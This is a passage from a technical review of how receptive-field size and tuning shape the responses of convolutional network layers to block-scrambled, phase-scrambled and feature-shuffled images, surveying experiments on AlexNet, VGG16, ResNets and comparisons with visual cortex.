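Take squares b pixels wide and a field r pixels wide. Along a row, the field can start at any of b places within a square, and b − r + 1 of these leave enough room for it to end inside the same square. The uncut share along the row is therefore 1 − (r − 1)/b. The same holds along a column, so for the whole field:

share of uncut fields = (1 − (r − 1)/b)², or zero if r is larger than b

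| Last convolution of block | Theoretical field (pixels) | Uncut with 56-pixel squares | Uncut with 28-pixel squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 14 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 4 | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 196 | 0 | 0 |

When an image is cut into 16 squares, the share of receptive fields that contain a cut rises from 14% in the first block to 100% in the fourth. This increase resembles a scrambling gradient, and it would be the same in an untrained network.

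The formula assumes that fields start at every pixel equally often. From the second block on, field positions are two or more pixels apart, so an exact count for a fixed grid of 56-pixel squares gives 0.62 and 0.08 in blocks 2 and 3 instead of 0.59 and 0.09. Jittering the grid removes this discrepancy. The formula also does not account for how many cuts a field contains. Blocks 4 and 5 both score zero, but a 92-pixel field in block 4 contains one or two cuts in each direction, while a 196-pixel field in block 5 that fits inside the picture contains all three.

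### Why the effective field is smaller

These figures overstate the damage, because pixels near the edge of the theoretical field have little influence on the unit. Influence follows a bell curve across the field, like the end points of a random walk with one step per layer. For n layers of equal weights with filters k wide, Luo and colleagues derive a standard deviation of √(n(k² − 1)/12). Twenty layers of three-wide filters give a theoretical field 41 pixels wide but a standard deviation of only 3.7 pixels, so about 95% of the influence along a row comes from the central 15 pixels. The theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the effective field grows only with the square root of that number.

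The same reasoning works for VGG16 if we measure each layer's step in image pixels and treat pooling as a plain average. The central regions that carry 95% of the influence are about 5, 11, 25, 52 and 106 pixels wide in the five blocks. With 56-pixel squares, the share of these regions left uncut is roughly 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 in the first three blocks and almost zero after that. The share still falls with depth, but more gradually between the first and third blocks.

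Trained weights are not equal, so it is better to measure the field. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured it in an AlexNet-type network in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. For each unit, they took the images that excited it most and covered a patch 11 pixels wide at about 5,000 places in each image. The places where covering the image changed the response most made up the unit's measured field. The last two columns below apply the uncut-field formula to both sets of sizes.

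| Layer | Theoretical field | Measured field | Uncut at 56 pixels, theoretical | Uncut at 56 pixels, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling | 19 | 17.9 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Second pooling | 67 | 36.7 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Third convolution | 99 | 51.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Fourth convolution | 131 | 60.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Last pooling | 195 | 70.3 | 0 | 0 |

From the first pooling step to the last, the theoretical receptive field grows tenfold, but the measured field grows only about fourfold. If the image is cut into four quarters, each 112 pixels wide, about 15% of the measured fields at the last pooling step lie entirely within one quarter, whereas none would at their theoretical size. Measured sizes also vary considerably within a layer. At the last pooling step, they average 70.3 pixels, with a spread of 21.6.

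#### Newer measurements

Later work supports the claim that effective fields are small, but it does not support the square-root rule. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) measured trained ResNets, whose skip connections let signals bypass layers. The theoretical fields of ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 are 427, 971 and 1,451 pixels wide, but the standard deviation of the effective field at the last feature map was close to 60 pixels in all three.

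*Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) reports a similar result for images 1,024 pixels wide. In ResNet-101, 99% of the influence came from a central region covering 23.4% of the image, and adding layers did not effectively enlarge the field. In a network with filters 31 pixels wide, that region covered 98.6%. Skip connections may well explain why the ResNet result differs from the square-root rule, since Luo and colleagues found that these connections shrink the effective field.

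But Kim's group compared the last layers of different networks, whereas a scrambling gradient is measured across the layers of one network, where the field does grow. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) measured ResNet-50 on 5,000 photographs and found that the effective field became 2.29 times as wide, on average, from one stage to the next. A standard deviation of 60 pixels is also not small for this test, because two standard deviations on either side span 240 pixels. That is more than the width of the picture, so even cutting it into quarters disturbs every unit in the last stage.

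The task matters too. In *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation*, dos Santos Silva and Comin (2026) trained 160 versions of a network to trace blood vessels. The effective field levelled off at around 20 pixels, and the network used a shrinking share of the theoretical field as the filters grew. An experimenter therefore has to measure the fields of the network under test, preferably on the same kind of photographs.

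#### Training widens the field

In a network that Luo and colleagues trained to label each part of a street scene, the effective field grew from about 100 pixels wide before training to almost 150 after it. The theoretical field was 505 pixels wide. If the test used squares 200 pixels wide, this growth would reduce the share of fields left uncut from 26% to 7%.

Transformers have no built-in local filters, so their receptive fields need not grow with depth before training. In *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained small transformers on simulated retinal waves, the bursts of activity that pass across the retina before birth. Receptive fields hardly grew from layer to layer in the untrained models but grew clearly in the trained ones. Training also made the later layers sensitive to shape. Because training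 changed both, comparing trained and untrained transformers is even less useful for distinguishing the two accounts than the same comparison in convolutional networks.

### A changed input need not mean a weaker response

The arithmetic so far predicts when a unit's input changes, but not that the unit's average response will fall. For a random filter, there is no reason it should.

Suppose that a filter's weights wᵢ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance C, and that the filter has no bias. For a patch with pixel values xᵢ, the output Σwᵢxᵢ varies from one random filter to another with mean zero and variance

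C × Σxᵢ²

After rectification, the average response is 0.40 times the square root of this variance. It depends on the pixel values only through the sum of their squares, so their order makes no difference. A patch full of seams therefore produces the same average response as an intact patch with the same sum of squares. Luo and colleagues add up variances in the same way when they trace influence back from a unit to the pixels.

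This changes little with depth. Rectification halves the average squared output, however the input is arranged. In a stack of random filters without pooling or biases, block scrambling therefore leaves the expected squared response of every layer unchanged, apart from border effects, whether the receptive fields are 5 or 500 pixels wide.

When the conditions fail, scrambling is more likely to raise the response of random filters than to lower it. For example, a car might fill half of the picture, with the other half a blank grey that normalisation turns into zeros. In the intact picture, half of the small fields give a response of 1 and half give 0, for an average of 0.50. A shuffle fine enough to mix car and background evenly within every field gives each field half the sum of squares of a field filled by the car. Each response is then √0.5, or 0.71, so the average rises by 41%.

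Max pooling works in the same direction. If four neighbouring outputs are identical, taking the largest changes nothing, and the average after rectification is 0.40 standard deviations. If they are independent, the average is 1.05. Seams make neighbouring outputs less alike, so a random layer with max pooling should, if anything, respond more to scrambled pictures. This can be tested on untrained networks.

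So field size needs help from tuning to produce a loss. The filters must respond to patterns that occur in photographs and that cuts destroy, which is what the single-layer network imagined at the start of the discussion had. A simple model keeps the two ingredients apart. Let u be the share of uncut fields and c the response of a cut field relative to an intact one. The layer's response, as a share of its response to the intact picture, is then

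u + (1 − u) × c

Random filters have a c of about 1, and a strict template has a c near 0. If c is 0.5 in every layer of VGG16, 56-pixel squares give responses of 0.93, 0.79, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.50 in the five blocks. Growing fields therefore lower the response through the fourth block even when tuning is the same in every layer. c probably falls as the number of cuts in a field increases, so the fifth block would drop below the fourth as well.

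### Two units with the same field

A unit tuned to photographs may still not be tuned to how their parts are arranged. For example, two units could both have 40-pixel fields and respond to the same two parts. One adds up the two parts wherever they lie in its field, while the other responds only when they are 20 pixels apart along a row, in a specific order.

If each part is small enough to count as a point, no cut can damage it. The first unit's response, averaged over the whole map, stays the same at every level of scrambling. The second unit needs both points to stay in the same square, which happens with probability 1 − 20/b, or zero if b is 20 or less. (With 56-pixel squares there is also a 5% chance that two neighbouring squares end up side by side again, which hardly changes the result.)

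Real parts have width, so cuts can pass through them, and the first unit then loses some of its response too. The last row of the table is calculated for parts 12 pixels square, assuming that any cut through a part removes its contribution.

| Unit | 56-pixel squares | 28-pixel squares | 14-pixel squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up two points anywhere | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Needs two points 20 pixels apart | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0 |
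| Adds up two 12-pixel parts anywhere | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

The second and third rows are almost the same, so a block series could hardly distinguish a unit that depends entirely on arrangement from one that ignores it. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022) object to image scrambling for this reason in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*. Knowing the size of the receptive fields does not help, since all three units could have fields of the same size.

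### Replotting the curves against relative block size

Comparisons between whole layers can still account for field size. The uncut share and the average number of cuts across a field both depend only on (r − 1)/b. If layers were tuned the same way apart from scale, each layer's loss would therefore depend only on the size of the squares relative to its fields. To test this, the experimenter measures each layer's average field size r on intact photographs before looking at any scrambling results, then plots every layer's normalised curve against b/r, on a logarithmic axis, instead of against b.

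If the curves coincide, differences in field size are enough to explain the gradient. With the theoretical fields of VGG16, for example, 7-pixel squares in block 1 and 56-pixel squares in block 3 both have a b/r of 1.4, so the two layers should keep about the same share of their response. (Dividing by r − 1 is more accurate for fields this small.) In ResNet-50, each stage's curve should look like the previous stage's curve shifted to squares 2.29 times as wide, or about 1.2 steps in a series where the width halves each time.

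If a deep layer's curve lies below the others at the same b/r, the layer is more fragile than its field size predicts, and a change in tuning must be the cause. A curve above the others means that the layer tolerates cuts unusually well, as a jumble detector with small parts would.

The usual series of square sizes is too narrow to compare some blocks. With squares from 56 down to 7 pixels, b/r runs from 11.2 to 1.4 in VGG16's first block and from 0.29 to 0.04 in its fifth, so these two curves never overlap. Experimenters can compare each block only with those one or two places away. They can also vary the field at a fixed depth, as Farahat and colleagues did by building networks with theoretical fields from 11 to 227 pixels.

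The result also depends heavily on how field size is measured. For the last pooling step of the network that Zhou and colleagues studied, 70-pixel squares have a b/r of 0.36 with the theoretical field and 1.0 with the measured one. Curves that coincide on one scale will generally not coincide on the other. Covering patches of the image is probably a better way to measure fields than using gradients, because a shuffle replaces whole patches, while gradients describe the effect of tiny changes in a pixel. Experimenters should not choose r to make the curves line up, because curves of similar shape would then coincide whatever the true field sizes were.

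### Why coinciding curves do not rule out composition

The features that a network composes may grow in step with its receptive fields. Suppose units in every layer need two features half a field apart, which is 20 pixels for a 40-pixel field and 98 pixels for a 196-pixel field. The chance that both features stay in one square is 1 − r/(2b), which depends only on the ratio of b to r. The replotted curves therefore coincide, even though every layer in this network depends on arrangement and the arrangements get larger with depth.

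Some evidence suggests that preferred features grow in this way. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* had online workers describe what the images that most excited each unit had in common. They named simple elements and colours more often for early layers, and objects and scenes more often for later ones. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) matched units in a scene classifier to labelled regions of photographs. Units matched 25 kinds of object part and 28 kinds of object at the third-to-last convolution, and 22 kinds of part and 51 kinds of object at the last. In VGG16, the theoretical receptive field grows from 132 to 196 pixels between those layers. Because the photographs were intact, a unit that responds to an object's parts in any arrangement would also have counted as an object detector, so these results are consistent with composition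 but don't establish it.

The measured field may itself be partly a product of composition. A unit that has learned to require a window above a wheel must use the pixels of both, so its effective field will be wider than that of a unit that requires only the wheel. Dividing by the effective field then removes some of the effect the experimenter is looking for. Dividing by the theoretical field avoids this problem, because training cannot change it, but exaggerates how much of the picture deep units use. Plotting the curves both ways is therefore useful, because if a deep layer is more fragile than the early ones on both scales, the result at least does not depend on the choice of field.

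## What trained networks do with scrambled images

Researchers have measured how the layers of trained networks respond to scrambled images, though mostly using synthetic textures or phase scrambling rather than shuffled blocks. These tests can show whether a layer depends on local combinations of edges, but they are less informative about whether it depends on the arrangement of larger parts, such as wheels below windows.

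### Textures and noise in AlexNet

Laskar and colleagues made a thorough early measurement on older networks in 2020. They showed AlexNet 225 synthetic textures from 15 families, and 225 noise images made by randomising the phases of the textures. A texture and its noise version have the same power spectrum, so a unit that responds more to the texture must be sensitive to something else, such as edges that meet in corners. They computed each unit's modulation index, with the texture as the intact image, and averaged it over each layer. They also searched each layer of AlexNet and VGG16 for 103 units that together matched the recordings from V2.

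| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, mean modulation index | −0.04 | 0.18 | −0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| AlexNet, error of the fit to V2 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| VGG16, error of the fit to V2 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The error is a distance over all 15 families, so an error of 0.22 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.06 in a family's index, and 0.63 to about 0.16.

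In macaques, the mean index, which is positive when responses are stronger to texture than to noise, is about 0 in V1 and 0.12 in V2. AlexNet shows a similar but larger increase between its first two layers. Only 11% of first-layer units have a positive index, compared with 94% in the second layer. A unit with an index of 0.18 responds 31% less to noise than to texture. The third layer has the opposite preference, with an index that corresponds to a 27% stronger response to noise, and the fourth and fifth layers respond about equally to both on average. These deeper layers still fit V2 well because the experimenters chose the units, and a layer with an average near zero can still contain 103 units with preferences that match V2.

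Some of the decline after layer 2 may come from the set-up. To match the receptive fields of V2, Laskar's group halved the stride of AlexNet's first layer and shrank the images from 256 to 64 pixels. With these changes, a second-layer field is 39 pixels wide and covers 156 pixels of the original image, close to the average of about 150 for the V2 neurons. The fields at the third, fourth and fifth convolutions are 55, 71 and 87 pixels wide, so the last two are wider than the 64-pixel image. Full-size images gave qualitatively similar results, which suggests that the set-up is not the main cause of the decline.

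A texture also has no large-scale layout for scrambling to destroy. A unit that responds to cars need not respond more strongly to bark than to noise, so a low index in layer 5 is compatible with units that detect cars by combining wheels and windows. But the result rules out the simplest expectation, that any kind of scrambling will produce a loss that grows from layer to layer.

*Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz, 2018), an earlier version of the work, measured the ratio of how much a unit's response varies between texture families to how much it varies between samples of one family. Samples of a family contain the same kinds of features in different places. The ratio rose from 0.18 in layer 1 of the network to 0.29 in layer 2, and from 0.4 in brain area V1 to 0.63 in V2. This suggests that second-layer units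 tolerate rearrangement better than first-layer units, because their responses depend more on which local features are present and less on where they are.

### What random weights remove

AlexNet's design alone does not produce the preference for textures. When Laskar's group kept the trained first layer but gave the second layer random weights, the second layer's mean index fell from 0.18 to 0.05. With random weights in both layers, the mean index was −0.02 in the first layer and 0.01 in the second. This agrees with the calculation for random filters, since phase scrambling does not change the sum of the squared pixel values over the whole image.

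The remaining 0.05 shows that a trained first layer helps even when the layers after it are untrained. Laskar and colleagues suggest that the first filters must match the frequencies and orientations common in natural images before a later layer can detect the structure of a texture.

Shuffling the trained weights within each filter keeps their values but destroys their spatial pattern. Networks with shuffled weights fit V2 only slightly better than networks with random weights, which had an error of 0.52. Adding a third and a fourth random layer did not improve the fit. The preference therefore depends on the pattern that training gives to the weights, not on the number of layers or the range of weight values.

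### Rectification and pooling

Laskar's group also measured the fit at successive steps inside AlexNet's second layer. Rectification reduced the error to 0.33, pooling reduced it to 0.22, and normalisation left it unchanged. The rank correlation with V2, which measures whether the same texture families produce the largest preferences, was 0.48 after rectification, 0.75 after pooling and 0.80 after normalisation.

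Rectification matters because positive and negative outputs otherwise cancel in the average. After rectification, the average reflects how often and how strongly a pattern occurs. Pooling keeps the largest outputs, which probably favours textures over phase-scrambled noise because textures produce a few very strong matches. But pooling also widens the receptive field from 31 to 39 pixels, so some of the improvement at this step could come from the larger field.

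### Field size in AlexNet and VGG16

The comparison with VGG16 suggests that field size matters. In VGG16, the error falls most sharply between layer 2, where the field is 16 pixels wide, and layer 3, where it is 44. AlexNet reaches an error similar to that of VGG16's layer 3 at its own layer 2, where the field is 39 pixels wide. The number of convolutions does not explain this, because the fit at layer 2 is much worse in VGG16 (0.42) than in AlexNet (0.22), even though VGG16 has had four convolutions by that point and AlexNet only two.

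A small field may contain too little of a texture. Laskar and colleagues point out that the statistics that distinguish texture from noise are weaker and more variable in small windows. They tried to enlarge the fields of VGG16's second layer relative to the textures by shrinking the images further, but the errors became unreasonably high, perhaps because the textures were too blurred.

This supports a limited version of the receptive-field account, in which a unit needs a large enough field to respond to the structure of a texture. A large field is not enough on its own, because the random networks had equally wide theoretical fields but almost no preference. AlexNet's deeper layers also suggest this, since their fields are even larger but their average preference is smaller. However, VGG16 and AlexNet differ in many ways besides field size, including the number and width of their filters.

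### Separating field size from depth

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2017) had already made a cleaner comparison in *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas*. They built networks in which units at different depths had fields of the same size. To do this, they divided the filters of one layer into two sets, one with small fields and one with fields as large as those of the next layer. They could then compare small and large fields at the same depth, and two depths with the same field size.

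The comparison used two kinds of network. One, SHMAX, learns without labels by finding features that let it reconstruct its input from only a few active units. The other was a small convolutional network with four main layers, trained on about 300,000 photographs. In both, units in the higher layer preferred textures to phase-scrambled noise more strongly than did units in the lower layer with receptive fields of the same size. Within a layer, larger receptive fields increased this preference in two of the three SHMAX versions, but not in the third or in the convolutional network.

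This is the best evidence so far that depth adds something beyond receptive field size in a trained network. However, only the theoretical receptive fields were equal, so the higher layer's effective fields could still have been larger or smaller. The images were also textures, so depth added sensitivity to local combinations of features, but not necessarily to the layout of an object.

Zhuang and colleagues also tested ordinary AlexNet and VGG-19, a 19-layer relative of VGG16, on 1,000 textures and 1,000 noise images from 25 families. The mean index was close to zero in the first layer of each network and generally rose from the second layer to the fifth, though AlexNet's third layer had a lower index than its second, as in the later study. Networks with random weights again showed no such preference.

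The two studies disagree about AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Zhuang's group found its strongest preference for textures over noise there, and Laskar's group found almost none. The difference could come from the image size (224 pixels against 64), or from Laskar's group changing the first stride and recording only from the centre of each map. The order of averaging could also matter. Zhuang's group computed an index for every pair of texture and noise images, left out pairs in which both responses were zero, and then averaged. If a unit responds with 4 to each of three textures and 12 to one noise image, all from different pairs, and with 0 to the rest, its average index over the four pairs is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Adding up its responses first gives 12 for textures and 12 for noise, so the index is 0. The order matters most for units that respond to few images, which tend to be more common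 in deep layers.

### Sparse responses

Zhuang and colleagues attribute much of the preference for textures to sparseness. A unit is sparse if it responds strongly to a few images and weakly or not at all to the others. When they varied a training setting that controls sparseness, the layer's mean index rose as sparseness increased. Replacing rectification in AlexNet with a smooth S-shaped function, which rarely gives an output near zero, made the responses much less sparse and lowered the index.

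A high threshold can create this link without any composition. For example, the edge filter with Laplace-distributed outputs for a photograph and normally distributed ones for its phase-scrambled version might respond by the amount its output exceeds a threshold. Its modulation index would then be −0.06 with a threshold of zero, 0.02 with a threshold of one standard deviation, and 0.42 with two. So if deeper units had higher thresholds, the index would rise with depth even if every unit were an edge detector.

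Sparseness alone cannot explain the preference for textures, because random networks with similarly sparse responses did not show it. A threshold favours textures only if the filter matches something that occurs in them, and random filters mostly do not. Still, anyone who finds an index that grows across layers under phase scrambling should report the sparseness of each layer, since sparseness could explain the growth without composition or field size.

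When Zhuang's group trained SHMAX and the small convolutional network only on phase-scrambled images instead of natural photographs, the networks' higher layers still preferred textures, though less strongly. One reason may be that phase scrambling leaves some structure intact. The correlations between a filter's outputs at different positions were similar in the textures and the noise (r = 0.78 across image pairs), but the correlations between different scales were not (r = 0.23).

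### Natural and scrambled videos in rats

Vinken and Op de Beeck (2021), in *Using deep neural networks to evaluate object vision tasks in rats*, reanalysed an experiment in which rats learned to choose a video of a rat over either a natural video of a moving object or a phase-scrambled version of a rat video. They trained a linear classifier on each layer of AlexNet, VGG16 and a related network for video, using the videos used to train the rats, and tested it on the videos used to test the rats.

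Classifiers on the first layers did almost as well as the rats when the alternative was scrambled, but were at chance when it was natural. With natural alternatives, classifiers did not reach the rats' level until the fourth convolution in AlexNet and the fourth block in VGG16. Untrained networks could also tell new rat videos from scrambled ones, but they never reached the rats' level with natural alternatives.

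Even a random network can tell intact images from phase-scrambled ones, so high accuracy on this task is weak evidence of composition. Random networks can do this despite their near-zero modulation indices because a classifier can use differences between units that cancel out in an average.

The researchers also compared the networks with recordings from seven rats that watched ten natural videos and scrambled versions of them without performing a task. The recordings came from V1 and from LI and TO, two areas further along the rat's probable counterpart of the ventral stream. The researchers calculated how much the pattern of neural responses differed between every two half-second pieces of video. They did the same for each network layer, then correlated the layer's differences with those from the rats.

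Natural and scrambled videos became easier to distinguish from V1 to TO and from early to later network layers. The table for TO matched the middle layers best, and the later layers matched LI and TO much better than V1. Untrained networks did not reproduce this pattern. The pattern remained when the researchers shrank the videos so that the receptive fields in AlexNet's early layers matched those in V1, so a mismatch in scale is less likely to explain it.

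These tables reflect more than the effect of scrambling. With 90 natural and 90 scrambled pieces, about half of the comparisons are between a natural piece and a scrambled one, and the rest are within one kind. A layer could therefore match TO partly because it represents differences between natural videos in a similar way. The match was also rough, since the rat and network tables were on average 2.27 times as far apart as the three networks' tables were from each other.

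### Silhouettes, phase scrambling and texforms

Long and Konkle (2018), in *The role of textural statistics vs. outer contours in deep CNN*, asked which features of a picture allow AlexNet to predict activity in human object-selective cortex. They made three altered versions of each of 120 pictures of large and small animals and objects: a silhouette, which keeps only the outer contour; a phase-scrambled image; and a texform, which keeps some texture and coarse form.

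The analysis measured how much of a layer's success at predicting the brain data from the original pictures an altered set could reproduce. If the originals explain a share R²(o) of the variation, the altered images R²(a) and both together R²(oa), then the shared part is

R²(o) + R²(a) − R²(oa)

For example, if the originals explain 0.39, the altered images 0.20 and both together 0.45, the shared part is 0.14, or 36% of what the originals explain.

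Phase-scrambled images accounted for much of the early layers' predictive power, while silhouettes accounted for rather little. Silhouettes overtook phase-scrambled images only in the last layer tested. Texforms, which people struggle to recognise, accounted for a substantial part in every layer tested. The deeper layers' predictive power therefore depends more on contours, which phase scrambling destroys, than the early layers' does, though much of it remains when the images are texforms.

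This resembles a scrambling gradient, but it concerns how well a layer predicts the brain, not how strongly it responds. The total to be explained also rises from 0.12 at the second convolution to 0.39 in the last layer tested, so equal percentages represent very different amounts. Long and Konkle also summed each filter's responses over the whole map, which discards a feature's position. The fully connected layers have no such map and can retain position. This difference may explain some of the late gain for silhouettes.

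### Selective units in untrained networks

Average responses in random networks show almost no preference for textures, but a selected group of units can behave quite differently. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) searched untrained copies of AlexNet for units that responded more to faces than to other images, testing each unit separately with a significance threshold of 0.001.

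| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-selective units | 0.008% | 0.047% | 0.491% | 0.534% | 0.579% |

At that threshold, about 0.05% of units would pass in the right direction by chance. The first two layers contain no more than that, while the fifth contains over ten times as many. These units responded less to shuffled patches of faces and to texforms of faces than to whole faces, and no more to either than to objects such as hands and chairs. Baek and colleagues conclude that the units are selective for whole faces, not for their parts.

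Part of the loss follows from how the units were chosen. The selection images included the scrambled faces, so a unit that responded strongly to them was less likely to qualify. The selection set did not include texforms, and the units also preferred new faces to other objects, so the choice of images does not explain everything.

Such units can arise by chance. The experimenters had matched the faces in size and position, so the faces shared a coarse pattern of light and dark. Among tens of thousands of random units, a few will respond to that pattern, and cutting up a face destroys it. The images that excited these units most, which the experimenters built from bright and dark blobs, looked roughly like faces. These units are sensitive to how brightness is arranged across a large field, but they have not been trained to combine eyes with a mouth.

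Fewer than 1% of units behave this way, too few to affect a layer's average much. The finding matters for studies that select "object units" and then scramble the objects. Both the number of these units and their sensitivity to scrambling can vary with depth even in an untrained network, so these studies have to apply the same selection to untrained and trained networks.

### The missing block series

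A search of work published up to December 2026 found no study that shows a convolutional network a graded series of block-scrambled objects and reports the average response of each layer. *A Model of the Ventral Visual System Based on Temporal Stability* applied image scrambling to the third level of a layered vision model as early as 2006. Since then, experimenters have mostly used scrambled images to study how networks label them.

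- *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) trained networks on small images, 32 pixels wide, whose patches had been shuffled. Cutting them into four slices per side already reduced accuracy considerably.
- *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to their input usually lost more accuracy from shuffling than ordinary ones. On the eight-by-eight grid, all of them did about equally badly.
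- *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* rearranged the parts of six silhouettes. VGG-19 gave the correct label a probability 2.26 times as high for the unscrambled versions, but five of the six scrambled objects still had the correct label among its top five.

Recent studies that measure several layers use other kinds of images. Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, measured how twelve alterations affected the layers of AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18. The closest to scrambling was rolling, which shifts the picture and moves whatever falls off one side to the other. This in effect cuts the picture into up to four rectangles and swaps them. Rolling reduced AlexNet's accuracy from 56% to 50% and ResNet18's from 70% to 66%. Inside the networks, its effect appeared partly as bars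 along the borders of the feature maps. Rolling creates only one seam in each direction, so it is too mild to show how large an intact piece a layer needs.

*Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* comes closer in design. It measures ResNet-50 at four depths, selects and tests units on separate images, and includes faces with the eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places. However, it uses only one such rearrangement rather than a graded series. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) identifies a group of units that resembles the lateral occipital complex. It finds them by comparing objects with words, whereas the brain studies compared objects with textures or scrambled pictures. The resemblance therefore does not show how the units respond to scrambling.

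A block study could fill the gap with ordinary equipment. It should use the four levels of the 1998 experiment, from 16 to 1,024 blocks, so that each layer's curve can be compared with that of the lateral occipital complex. VGG16 would be a good starting point because its field sizes can already be used to predict each layer's results if tuning does not change with depth. Testing several untrained copies would show whether random layers with max pooling really respond more to shuffled pictures. ResNet-50 and a network with very large filters should follow, since their effective fields grow differently.

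*Hierarchically Compositional Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) scrambled images in two directions, from coarse to fine and from fine to coarse. In the fine-to-coarse series, the small pieces move first and the overall layout survives until late. Both series end with the same fully scrambled image, so any difference between a layer's response curves comes from the steps in between. A layer that depends on whole parts, such as wheels, should lose its response early in the fine-to-coarse series, while a layer that responds only to the coarse layout should lose it early in the coarse-to-fine series.

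The study should also publish the response of every filter to every image, averaged over positions. For VGG16's thirteen convolutional layers, this is only 4,224 numbers per image. Other researchers could then calculate both the pooled index and the unit-by-unit index, and check whether a disagreement like the one over AlexNet's fifth layer comes from the network or from the formula.

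## Scrambling features inside the network and restricting receptive fields

Scrambling squares cut from a photograph of a car both damages the wheels and moves them, so either change could cause a drop in the network's response. Farahat and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the photograph intact and shuffling the feature vectors the network computes from it. A feature vector is the list of numbers, one per filter, at one position in a layer's maps. If one vector describes part of a wheel and another describes part of a window, swapping them leaves each one describing an undamaged patch of the photograph. The filters that read pixels process only the intact photograph, so the swap adds no straight edges and doesn't make smooth paint look rough.

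Feature shuffling also lets the experimenter hold the receptive field constant. The experimenter can compare two networks with the same layers and receptive fields, shuffling the feature vectors in only one. Receptive field size then can't explain a difference between them.

### A base network and a follow-up network

The experiment, published as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in 2023, starts with a base network trained to label pictures. Farahat's group built five versions, with receptive fields of 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels in the last convolutional layer. All five have ten residual units (groups of three convolutions with a skip connection) and the same strides. They differ only in the width of the middle filter in each unit. In the 11-pixel version, that filter is three positions wide in the first two units and one wide in the other eight, which add depth without widening the field.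 In the 227-pixel version, it is five wide throughout. Like Le and Borji, Farahat's group calls these theoretical fields "effective".

After training, the researchers removed the base network's classification layer and froze its other weights. They then attached a follow-up network of four residual units and trained it to classify the pictures using the base network's last feature map. The base network's strides multiply to 8, so a 224 × 224 pixel picture gives 28 × 28 = 784 feature vectors. With the follow-up network on top, even the 11-pixel version has a receptive field 235 pixels wide, which is wider than the picture.

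A follow-up network that receives the vectors in their original positions can learn that wheels lie below windows. A network given the same 784 vectors in shuffled order has the same depth, number of weights and 235-pixel receptive field, but the vectors representing wheels and windows are no longer in their original positions.

### The controls

- **Filters one position wide.** Another follow-up network has only these filters and no strides. It adds depth but cannot combine positions, so it shows how much of a gain comes from depth alone.
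- **A fixed shuffle in training.** The researchers drew one random permutation and applied it to every picture while training a new follow-up network.
- **Random shuffles at test.** A follow-up network trained on vectors in place receives shuffled ones.
- **Local shuffles at test.** Vectors trade places only with their neighbours, which keeps the overall layout.
- **Wide networks.** Larger filters have more weights, so the researchers also trained an 11-pixel network with enough extra filters to match the number of weights in the 227-pixel network.

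The fixed shuffle removes less information than it seems to. Every picture undergoes the same permutation, so a network that could treat each position separately could learn to undo it. A convolutional network mostly can't do this because it applies the same filters everywhere, but *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) reports that such networks learn much more about absolute position than one might expect. Accuracy with a fixed shuffle may therefore be a little higher than it would be if the images had no usable arrangement.

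Random shuffles at test time have the opposite weakness. The follow-up network was not trained on such input and could fail because the input is unfamiliar. Local shuffles check for this, since they also create unfamiliar neighbours. The check works best for the 11-pixel base, where neighbouring receptive fields overlap by only 3 pixels. In the 95-pixel base they overlap by 87, so swapping two neighbours probably changes little.

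### Sketches, animals and ImageNet

The three datasets differ in how much surface detail a network can learn from. Sketchy has 75,471 black-and-white drawings in 125 categories, and the drawings show contours but no texture. Animals has 37,322 colour photographs in 50 categories. ImageNet includes both animals and man-made objects.

Accuracy rose with receptive field size on both sketches and animals, more steeply on sketches, and then levelled off. The wide network did only slightly better than the ordinary network with an 11-pixel field. On sketches it was less accurate than an ordinary network with a 15-pixel field, so its extra weights explain little of the benefit of larger fields.

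| | Sketches | ImageNet | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from a follow-up network, vectors in place | Large for small fields | Small | Small |
| Gain with filters one position wide | Slight | Slight | Slight |
| Gain with a fixed shuffle in training | Reduced, for the 11- and 23-pixel bases | None | None |
| Loss from random shuffles at test | Very strong | Intermediate | Weak |

The losses at test were greatest for the bases with the smallest fields, and local shuffles did much less harm than global ones.

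The sketch results are good evidence that a convolutional network can compose features. Depth alone brought only a slight gain, and when receptive field and depth were equal, most of the remaining gain depended on keeping the feature vectors in their original positions. For animals, fur and colour are probably enough for identification, so training does little to make the network use arrangement as well. The same design used arrangement for sketches, so the animal results don't show that networks are unable to use it.

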